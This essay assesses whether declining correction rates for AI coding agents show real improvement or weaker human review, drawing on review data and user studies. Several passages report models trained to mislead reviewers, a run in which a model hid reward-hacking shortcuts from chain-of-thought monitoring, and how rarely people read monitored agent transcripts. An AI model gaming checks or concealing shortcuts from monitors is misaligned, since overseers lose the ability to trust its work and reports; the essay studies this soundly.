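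A drop that large is unlikely at these fault rates. Most of the studies compared a prevalence of 50% with one of 2–5%, and Caruso and colleagues found that smaller gaps produce smaller shifts, so halving the fault rate from 40% to 20% should have a milder effect. The effect may be more serious once agents get only one change in ten wrong, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory miss rates of 40% or more for targets at or below 10% prevalence. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results.

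A better reason to doubt that the effect carries over to code review is that it may depend on immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that it was considerably stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, it appeared only with this feedback. Without it, people sorting items into categories can do the opposite and start to include things they would previously have left out as a category becomes rarer. Reviewers often wait weeks to learn that they missed a fault, if they ever learn it, and they have to decide for themselves what is bad enough to correct. As agents improve, reviewers might therefore start to object to smaller flaws, and the correction rate would then understate the improvement. But radiologists don't learn immediately whether they have missed a cancer either, and Evans and colleagues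 still found a large effect.

People seem to respond to how common they *believe* targets are. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays. Further experiments suggested that this worked because Ts seemed more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling the extra ones. If engineers behave the same way, a new model's reputation for reliability could lower the catch rate before its code had improved. Corrections would then fall only because checking had weakened (Story B), even though every engineer was still trying to check properly.

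### Faults that are harder to see

The catch rate can also fall even if reviewers stay just as careful, because agents may stop making obvious mistakes before they stop making subtle ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 faulty changes are obvious and reviewers catch 95% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and reviewers catch 55%. The overall catch rate is again 75%. If the next model makes no obvious mistakes but just as many subtle ones, the catch rate falls to 55%. Reviewers then correct 11 changes and miss 9, the same result as in the low-prevalence example.

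Training can make this worse if it rewards a model for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that an automatic substitute predicts they would. For programming, the researchers first watched people check code, which they mostly did by writing a few simple tests, and then rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more for correct verdicts.

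The students accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs before this training and 47.9% after it, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. They approved more programs overall, but hardly more of the programs were correct. The faulty ones had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and they often passed every test a student wrote. The catch rate fell from about 70% to 52%, which by itself would cut corrections by about a quarter.

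The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was tiny by current standards and its reward was much cruder than necessary. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing all the tests for a problem, its programs improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. Nine of the ten students did worse after the original training, but ten is a small sample. The result shows that such training *can* teach a model to get past reviewers, and that a better reward can largely prevent this.

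More recently, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A shortcut here means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task properly. The run did not contribute to any production model. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

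If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. But no human reviewers took part, so the run is not evidence that people miss more faults when they read the code itself. It is more relevant to reviewers and AI judges who rely on an agent's account of its work. The run also resulted from an avoidable error, and Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

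Correction rates would have the same problem if a company trained its agents to avoid being corrected. An agent can avoid a correction by writing better code or by writing code whose faults are harder to notice, and the training would reward both equally.

### Whether reviewers still understand the code

A reviewer needs to know what a function should do to notice that it handles a case wrongly. People used to learn much of this by writing the code and fixing their own mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when an AI assistant does part of that work. They gave two short coding tasks to 52 developers who had never used Trio, the Python library the tasks required, which runs several operations at once. Half the developers had an assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on the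 library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to catching an agent's faults. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The gap was smallest on reading code, which both groups had done.

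Scores varied widely with how developers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are very small, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better scores may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves. Still, it seems possible for developers to let the assistant write the code and understand it too, if they spend a few more minutes.

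Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, agrees that people learn less from a task when they hand it over, but doubts that the study proves much more. Half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, which hides any gain in speed. The assistant used GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time. Goedecke also points out that a developer who learns less from each task but completes many more tasks may learn as much overall. The study also differs from work at AI labs, where many engineers already know their codebase well. Their understanding would erode gradually as agents rewrote the parts they knew and added new ones.

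Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits code directly, which is closer to current practice. In their study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with the agent and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit before accepting it. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When students then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students with equally good games, those who had used the agent did worse.

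Professionals report similar problems. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking with losing both an understanding of the code and a sense of owning it, and concludes that seniority does not reliably protect against this. It describes firm coding conventions as a partial remedy, because team members who know what a change should look like can understand one they did not write.

None of these studies counted the faults that people caught in someone else's work, so they don't show how far the catch rate falls. They do suggest that the rate could stay low even after engineers start paying attention again, because engineers who no longer understand the code can't regain that understanding just by deciding to read carefully.

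### When checking less makes sense

People can resist these tendencies to some extent. Bodkin and colleagues report a 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias. Incentives also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward. An engineer whose own experiment depends on the code is accountable and has an incentive to find faults. But being watched may not be enough, since Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection overall without reducing the low-prevalence effect. Accountability may also weaken when an engineer knows that an AI reviewer and a colleague will also review the change.

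People can also trust a machine too little and waste time redoing work that was fine. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability, so an engineer with calibrated trust should check an agent less as it improves. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about the low-prevalence effect. They argue that doubting one has seen something very rare is usually sensible, although it is a bad habit in cancer screening.

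A simple calculation shows when a review is worth the time. Let *f* be the share of changes that are faulty, *c* the share of faults that a careful review catches, *L* the time that an escaped fault costs later and *t* the time that the review takes. Reviewing saves time on average if

*f* · *c* · *L* > *t*

Suppose a review takes half an hour and catches 75% of faults, and each fault that escapes takes four hours to deal with. Reviewing then saves time as long as more than about 17% of changes are faulty. At a fault rate of 20%, a sensible engineer reviews everything and corrects 15 changes in every 100. At 10%, the same engineer reviews nothing and corrects none. The agent's fault rate has halved, but the correction rate has fallen to zero, and more faults escape than before (10 instead of 5). Premise 2 is therefore false even though the engineer has made no mistake. Showing that it is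 rational to check less justifies the engineers' behaviour, but does little to justify using the correction rate as a measure.

A careful engineer would keep reading code where a fault could do serious harm long after they had stopped reading the rest. A fault that silently corrupts a month of experiments, for example, has a far larger *L* than a misplaced button. If engineers work this way, their overall catch rate falls, but they still catch most of the serious faults. They also need to estimate *f*, which they do largely by finding faults. An engineer who checks less finds fewer faults, and may take this as further evidence that the agent is reliable.

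The catch rate fell by about a quarter in Wolfe's experiment, a fifth in the radiologists' and a quarter in Wen and colleagues'. If the drops that Wolfe and Wen measured both applied in full, corrections would fall by about 44% with no change in the number of faults. This worst case would more than explain the falls of 25–30% in OpenAI's November figures, but not the fall of two thirds in Anthropic's.

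This limit does not apply if people stop reading the code altogether. Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers who describe something close to this. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks "at raw code anymore". The other, who posts as roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

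## What review records show about scrutiny of AI-written code

Selsam and roon were describing their own habits, which cannot establish how well a whole company checks its code. Open-source projects leave much fuller evidence, because most keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores who reviewed each pull request, what they wrote and when they approved it. But GitHub doesn't record how closely anyone read the code, so a reviewer who studies every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" after ten seconds.

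### What code review achieved before agents

A reviewer usually sees a change as a list of added and deleted lines. To judge it, the reviewer must know how the rest of the program works, but most of the program is not on the screen. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Review also spread knowledge of the code through the team and prompted alternative solutions, according to Farrag's survey of earlier research in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

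Farrag cites research on industrial and student code reviews in which most of the defects found concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, rather than what it visibly did. Fewer review comments may therefore mean that agents write tidier code, even if they make as many functional mistakes as before.

Review seems to protect against bugs. Shane McIntosh and colleagues (2014) examined three open-source projects and found more defects after release where people had reviewed a smaller share of the changes. Later research that Farrag cites found that such defects were strongly related to the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it. These are correlations, and neglected parts of a program may get both worse code and less review. But if they hold for AI-written code, a company could keep reviewing every change and still catch fewer bugs as its engineers become less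 familiar with the codebase.

### Open-source AI projects since 2024

Bodkin and colleagues analysed the public records closest to the work of an AI lab, which cover 2,135 open-source repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) from 224 organisations. Of these repositories, 1,278 belonged to 179 AI developers, and the other 857 were AI projects at larger organisations. The researchers compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only activity in the eight weeks after each pull request was opened, so that older changes did not have longer to collect comments.

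A change counted as AI-assisted if the agent had left a mark, such as a signature in the code's history, a bot account or a characteristic label. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a mark. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no mark by default and some ways of merging erase marks. The comparison group of unmarked changes therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which would make AI-assisted and unassisted changes look more alike than they are.

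Bodkin and colleagues first measured the review rate, the share of merged changes that at least one person other than the author had formally reviewed. The rate stayed near 80% for unmarked changes and was lower for AI-assisted changes in every month, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap disappears if each project is weighted by its number of active contributors instead of its number of pull requests. Suppose two projects each merge 100 AI-assisted changes. One has ten developers and reviews 80% of the changes, while the other has a single developer and reviews 20%. The review rate across all changes is 50%, but weighting by developers gives about 75%. So the typical contributor works on a project that reviews AI-assisted changes as often as any others, but a disproportionate share of AI-assisted changes comes from projects that review less. A company's correction rate counts changes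 or sessions, so it is more comparable to the unweighted figure.

The researchers set aside 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. With these accounts included, the share of all merged changes with a human review fell from about 77% in March 2024 to 68% in June 2026. But the share barely changed in the 332 projects that were active throughout the study (77% and 78%), so the overall fall comes from projects that joined the sample later.

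Among reviewed changes, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024, when the researchers detected no AI use, and June 2026. By then, AI-assisted changes received comments at 36% of the early 2024 rate, and unmarked changes at 46%.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, unmarked | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
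| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows, derived from the monthly data, make the decline look less dramatic. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the average AI-assisted change was twice as long as a change in early 2024. Longer changes therefore account for most of the fall in comments per line. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers wouldn't be expected to read closely.

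Someone still has to check the extra lines. If faults per line had stayed the same and comments tracked the faults that reviewers caught, a catch rate of 75% in early 2024 would have fallen to 27%. Faults per line would have had to fall by about 64% for the catch rate to stay the same. That is possible, because agents improved a great deal over these two years, but the study did not measure faults. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline in comments per line suggests reduced attention, but they warn that a change in such a metric does not prove that people understand the code less well.

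From October 2025 to June 2026, human comments per line fell by about a third in both the marked and unmarked groups. The decline in the unmarked group is a reason to doubt that better AI code is the whole explanation. Undetected AI use in that group could account for some of the similarity. So could AI reviewers that deal with problems before a person looks, since these counts exclude automated comments. Busy reviewers may also be commenting less on everyone's work.

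### Pull requests from coding agents

Most other studies use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. *AIDev* (2026), the paper that describes it, lists tens of thousands of accompanying reviews and comments. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from more popular projects. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests in that subset, and Claude Code wrote only 459. The subset therefore contains little direct evidence about Claude Code, the agent behind Anthropic's figures.

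Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most pull requests in this subset received no review, and only 16% had a human reviewer. In projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's had a human reviewer. The low overall figure may reflect the kind of project, such as one with a single developer, more than how people treat agents.

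Duma and colleagues separated instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, from other human comments. In the shared projects, these instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 2% on people's. People wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one, excluding these instructions and routine commands to other tools. Including both narrows the gap to 0.66 against 0.79. The wider count seems fairer, since telling an agent to fix its mistake is a correction, even if the comment is brief.

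The share of changes that people ignore depends just as much on definitions. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also used AIDev, but looked only at closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Just 11% had no human comment. Quoted alone, that figure would suggest diligence, while Duma and colleagues' 84% without a human reviewer would suggest rubber-stamping.

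*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that whether agents' pull requests received more or less independent review than people's depended on how it classified the developer who had started the agent. That developer's approval can count as a second person's review of the agent's work or as an author's approval of their own. The developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer of 40% of agents' pull requests, while 22% of people's pull requests had no reviewer other than their author.

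Agarwal and colleagues also found the best evidence that projects are not generally moving toward merging code without review. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the level for human pull requests, about 14%. Developers seem to have merged agents' work casually at first, then started to review it as they would a colleague's. But agents' changes still received less discussion per line than human changes, and projects merged them several times faster.

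Quick merging and high merge rates are poor measures of scrutiny. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests but 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot agent. Better code may explain part of the gap. But a developer who checks an agent's work privately, and opens a pull request only once it looks right, will also have a high merge rate, and the public record will not include the corrections made beforehand.

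Automated reviewers now write much of the review commentary. In Duma and colleagues' shared projects, they wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests and 56% of the comments on people's. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only bots had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Developers abandoned far more of the bot-reviewed pull requests, perhaps because nobody cared enough to look at them, so the lower merge rate does not show that bots are stricter.

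### Whether reviewers become more lenient with experience

Research on complacency would suggest following the same reviewers over time, which none of the comparisons above does. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, the share of reviews that formally requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

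The rate of requested changes therefore halved, as the correction rate does in Stories A, B and C, and the same three explanations are possible. Yu and colleagues favour weaker checking, which they call reflexive habituation. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience with agents than to the date. This is evidence against better models as the main cause, because a new model becomes available to new and experienced reviewers on the same day. The pull requests did not get shorter either.

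But experience with an agent can improve the code as well as make the reviewer less attentive. The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task, and someone who has worked with an agent for months knows which tasks it handles well and how to describe them. Length is also a crude measure of difficulty, so the work may have become easier.

The researchers also compared reviews of agents' pull requests with reviews of people's in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work 31% of the time and people's work 38% of the time. By June, the approval rate for agents was about ten percentage points higher than for people, because the agents' rate had risen and people's had fallen. Tired or overloaded reviewers would presumably have become more lenient with everyone. These reviewers had come to treat agents differently, which could reflect misplaced trust or a correct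 judgement that the agents had improved.

Yu and colleagues' argument from comments is weaker, because good code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. They take the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection, and reason that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. The reviewers whose approvals rose most were also those whose comments fell most, but this is unsurprising because people rarely write a long list of complaints and then approve the change.

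In a follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether the comments that reviewers still wrote had become less substantive. They measured how varied the wording was, how often comments named particular files or functions, and how often they asked a question or proposed an action. None of these measures declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers seem to have commented less often but as specifically as before. This fits selective reading at least as well as mindless approval, since reviewers acting out of habit might be expected to write vaguer comments.

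### What staff at the AI companies report

Open-source reviewers are often volunteers, while engineers at an AI lab work full-time on code that their own experiments depend on. The labs do not publish review rates, so evidence about how they review code comes mainly from what staff have said.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude, and they described actively checking its output, particularly when the stakes were high. One security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only an experienced person would have seen the problem. Another engineer said their trust in Claude had grown as it had with Google Maps, which they used at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for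 the daily commute. Some staff worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude.

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic described human code review as a new bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity, but they are a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. Unless engineers gave up most of their other work, they must be spending much less time on each line than they used to.

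The word "bottleneck" also counts against the most extreme interpretation, that everyone at Anthropic approves changes unread, because human review would then not hold anything up. The company apparently still made at least some code wait for a person in mid-2026, although it says it is moving towards less of this. Bodkin and colleagues quote a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that describes stages of AI adoption and places Anthropic at the third, "pushing toward 4". At the third stage, automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive are the safeguards, and people step in only for exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

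Selsam, of OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. According to roon, staff there have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced. Neither man gave figures for colleagues. Selsam was also writing a personal statement on AI risk, so he had reason to emphasise what alarmed him. Someone who does not read code may still check it by running it or comparing its results with an earlier experiment. These checks can catch a crash or an implausible result, but are less likely to catch an error that produces plausible numbers.

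### The tiny share of transcripts that people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts (session logs) a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. For OpenAI, the report infers that between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions are escalated for review.

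This figure measures safety review, not code review. The monitors flag potentially harmful behaviour, such as an agent getting around a security control, and the people who read the flagged transcripts check for the same thing. The figure does not count engineers who read pull requests line by line or who watch the agent work and correct it. If a thousand sessions lead to a hundred merged changes and engineers read all hundred carefully, the code review rate is 100%, even if no safety reviewer opens a transcript.

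Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff of review" to mean both monitoring behaviour and checking the quality of work, which makes the two easy to confuse. They note that public data mainly cover monitoring. The figure is relevant to whether a company would notice an agent working against it, but it is not evidence for or against Premise 2.

### How far the evidence supports rubber-stamping

Some findings count against the idea that approval has become a formality. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), this analysis found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds suggest that reviewers who engage with AI code find things to dispute. But approving a change without comment produces no conversation,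 so an analysis of conversations would miss most rubber-stamping.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they read AI-written code selectively. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. While 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code about the same way as others, and 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were needlessly large or complex. Such a reviewer might well notice that an agent has solved the wrong problem but miss an incorrect condition in the code.

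People therefore probably give each line of AI-written code less attention than they gave human-written code a few years ago. The evidence that they approve changes without any real examination is much weaker, and it is strongest for individual researchers and for accounts that merge hundreds of changes. None of these studies counted the faults that reviewers missed, so the size of any fall in the catch rate is unknown. That is still a problem for Premise 2, which requires the catch rate to have stayed level while the amount of code to review multiplied.

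The review records offer Anthropic limited support on another point. If engineers were correcting agents less during a task only because they were saving their objections for the pull request, reviewers should now be writing more comments on each change. In the open-source AI projects, they write about a quarter fewer. Anthropic's own records might differ, since its AI reviewer may raise many of those objections first.

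## Whether the work given to AI has become easier or harder

How often people correct a coding agent depends partly on what they ask it to do. An engineer who knows that agents handle a certain kind of job badly can do it by hand, which leaves no agent's mistakes to correct. If engineers have become better at choosing which jobs to give agents, corrections will fall even if the agents and reviewers stay the same (Story C). Premise 3, that the work people give to AI has not become easier to get right, rules this out.

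### Choices that lower the correction rate

Suppose an engineer gives an agent 100 tasks in a month and has to correct 20, including all 15 that involve an old, badly documented part of the codebase. The next month, the engineer has a similar set of 100 tasks but does the 15 that involve the old code by hand. The agent gets the other 85, and the engineer corrects 5 of them. The correction rate falls from 20% to about 6%, even though the agent is no better and does less of the work than before.

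Engineers can also lower the correction rate by dividing a job into smaller pieces. Take a job with four steps, where the agent has an 80% chance of getting each step right, regardless of how the others went. If the agent does the whole job in one session, the chance that the session needs correction is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the engineer runs a separate session for each step and checks each result before going on, only 20% of sessions need correction. An average of 0.8 steps per job still go wrong, and the engineer now writes four sets of instructions instead of one.

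Because agents are cheap, people also take on jobs that nobody would have done before. If engineers correct 40 of 100 ordinary tasks, then add 100 small cleanup jobs and correct 5 of those, the correction rate falls from 40% to 22.5% even though the number of corrections rises from 40 to 45. Anthropic describes its staff using Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the fixes, though clearly valuable, added to the company's output without replacing much human work.

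### Harder tasks can hide progress

People also give better agents harder work, which pushes the correction rate up. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are easy and 20 are hard, and the agent gets 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones wrong. Reviewers who catch every mistake will correct 28 tasks. A new model halves both error rates, so engineers start giving it 80 hard tasks and 20 easy ones. Reviewers now correct 26, so the correction rate has barely fallen even though the agent is much better. Something similar could explain why objections stayed level in Baumann and colleagues' sessions while more of the agents' code survived.

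There is some evidence that the work given to agents at OpenAI has become harder in some ways and easier in others. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them, apparently because researchers now take these problems to agents. If researchers needed another team's help with these problems, they were probably not easy. But OpenAI also reports especially notable growth in the use of agents to monitor training runs, the work at which agents later had their highest reported success rate.

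Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions from Claude Code users in general and found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The estimate rose more within some types of work, including by 43% for building new things, so the shift between types does not explain all of the increase. This is evidence against the idea that people have been giving Claude Code more trivial work. However, a freelancer's price reflects how much work a job would be for a person, and a long job can still be easy for an agent.

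### Sorting sessions by difficulty

Comparing tasks of similar difficulty should remove most of these effects, if the difficulty ratings mean the same thing from month to month. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic used a language model to sort the tasks into the four tiers.

Anthropic's top tier consists of problems with no clear specification, and how clearly engineers specify a task depends on how much they trust the agent. In 2025 an engineer might have written a page of instructions for moving some data to a new storage system, and a year later might type one line for the same job. A model reading the two requests could classify the first as routine and the second as open-ended.

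If enough tasks move between tiers in this way, the success rate can rise in both tiers even though no task's result changes. Suppose agents succeed at 80 of 100 routine tasks and 30 of 100 open-ended ones. Then 40 of the harder routine tasks, including 24 successes, are relabeled as open-ended. The routine tier now has 56 successes out of 60 (93%) and the open-ended tier has 54 out of 140 (39%), but the total is still 110 out of 200. Cancer survival statistics have the same problem. When better scans move patients from one stage to the next, survival can improve at every stage even if nobody lives longer.

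The labels can also drift the other way. If the model that assigns the tiers is given a record of the session, it may label a problem routine because the agent solved it in five minutes. The open-ended tier would then be left with the problems the agents struggled to solve, and its success rate would understate how much the agents had improved.

Relabelling can't plausibly explain all of the rise in Anthropic's success rate on open-ended tasks, from about 26% to 76%. The same article reports that success on trivial tasks rose from under 80% in September 2025 to about 90% in May 2026. If the agents had not improved, the trivial rate would still be under 80%, and more than nine in ten of the tasks labelled open-ended would have to be as easy as trivial ones to bring the open-ended average up to 76%.

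OpenAI grouped tasks by estimates of how long each would take a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Estimated time is therefore a poor guide to how difficult short tasks are for AI, but a reasonable one for the two-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's November figures.

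The estimates may still be wrong, but a constant error has little effect on a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect METR's measurements of AI progress. Some of those times were rough estimates because nobody had completed the task. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the estimated length of task that models can handle by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than the width of OpenAI's groups, each of which spans a doubling of time. Yet the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

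A change in the kind of work inside each group is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code that serves models to users (25%). If a group contained only these two kinds of work, shifting 10% of its tasks from serving to monitoring would raise its success rate by about 5 points. Shifting 40% would raise it by about 22 points, which equals the rise OpenAI reported for tasks of four to eight hours. That would be an extreme change in seven months, but a smaller one could easily account for a quarter of the rise.

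Abandoned work also complicates the comparison. In Anthropic's study, 19% of apparent novices' troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted these as failures but left out the 7.7% of all sessions that had no clear goal, which may include some where the user gave up before explaining what they wanted. A counted failure lowers the success rate only for the month it happens in, so the rate improves afterwards if the user never tries that kind of task again. OpenAI's September chart left out points based on few sessions or users, so a group of tasks that most researchers had given up on could disappear from it.

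### METR's trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance rather than the user decides which tasks people do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They submitted 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Becker discussed the results with McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

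The slowdown result is out of date, since the agents of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But the developers misjudged how AI affected their work, which is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. It also raises some doubt about whether people can tell which tasks suit AI, though someone may be wrong about the average effect and still know which tasks go better than others.

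METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, but this time the developers' choices interfered with the measurement. Many people did not want to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective, but it thinks the main reason was that they now expected more from AI.

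On the more than 800 tasks that METR did get, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. For example, if the missing tasks made up a fifth of the work and AI would have halved the time they took, a 4% saving would become 13%.

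This habit made AI look less useful in METR's trial, because the trial lost the tasks that suited AI best. It has the opposite effect on a company's correction rate. Staff do the tasks that suit AI worst themselves, so those tasks are missing from the records of agent sessions and the agents look more reliable. Some of METR's developers also said that they took on different work when they had agents, to make use of what the agents were good at. This is direct evidence that people choose tasks to fit the AI, at least in open-source software. The trial does not show that they choose more selectively every month, as they would have to for this habit to produce a steady fall in corrections.

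### Tasks that users did not choose

Tests that give every model the same tasks avoid this problem because the difficulty stays the same from one model to the next. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

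METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Users' choices can't have produced this increase, so the agents have improved very quickly, at least on such tasks.

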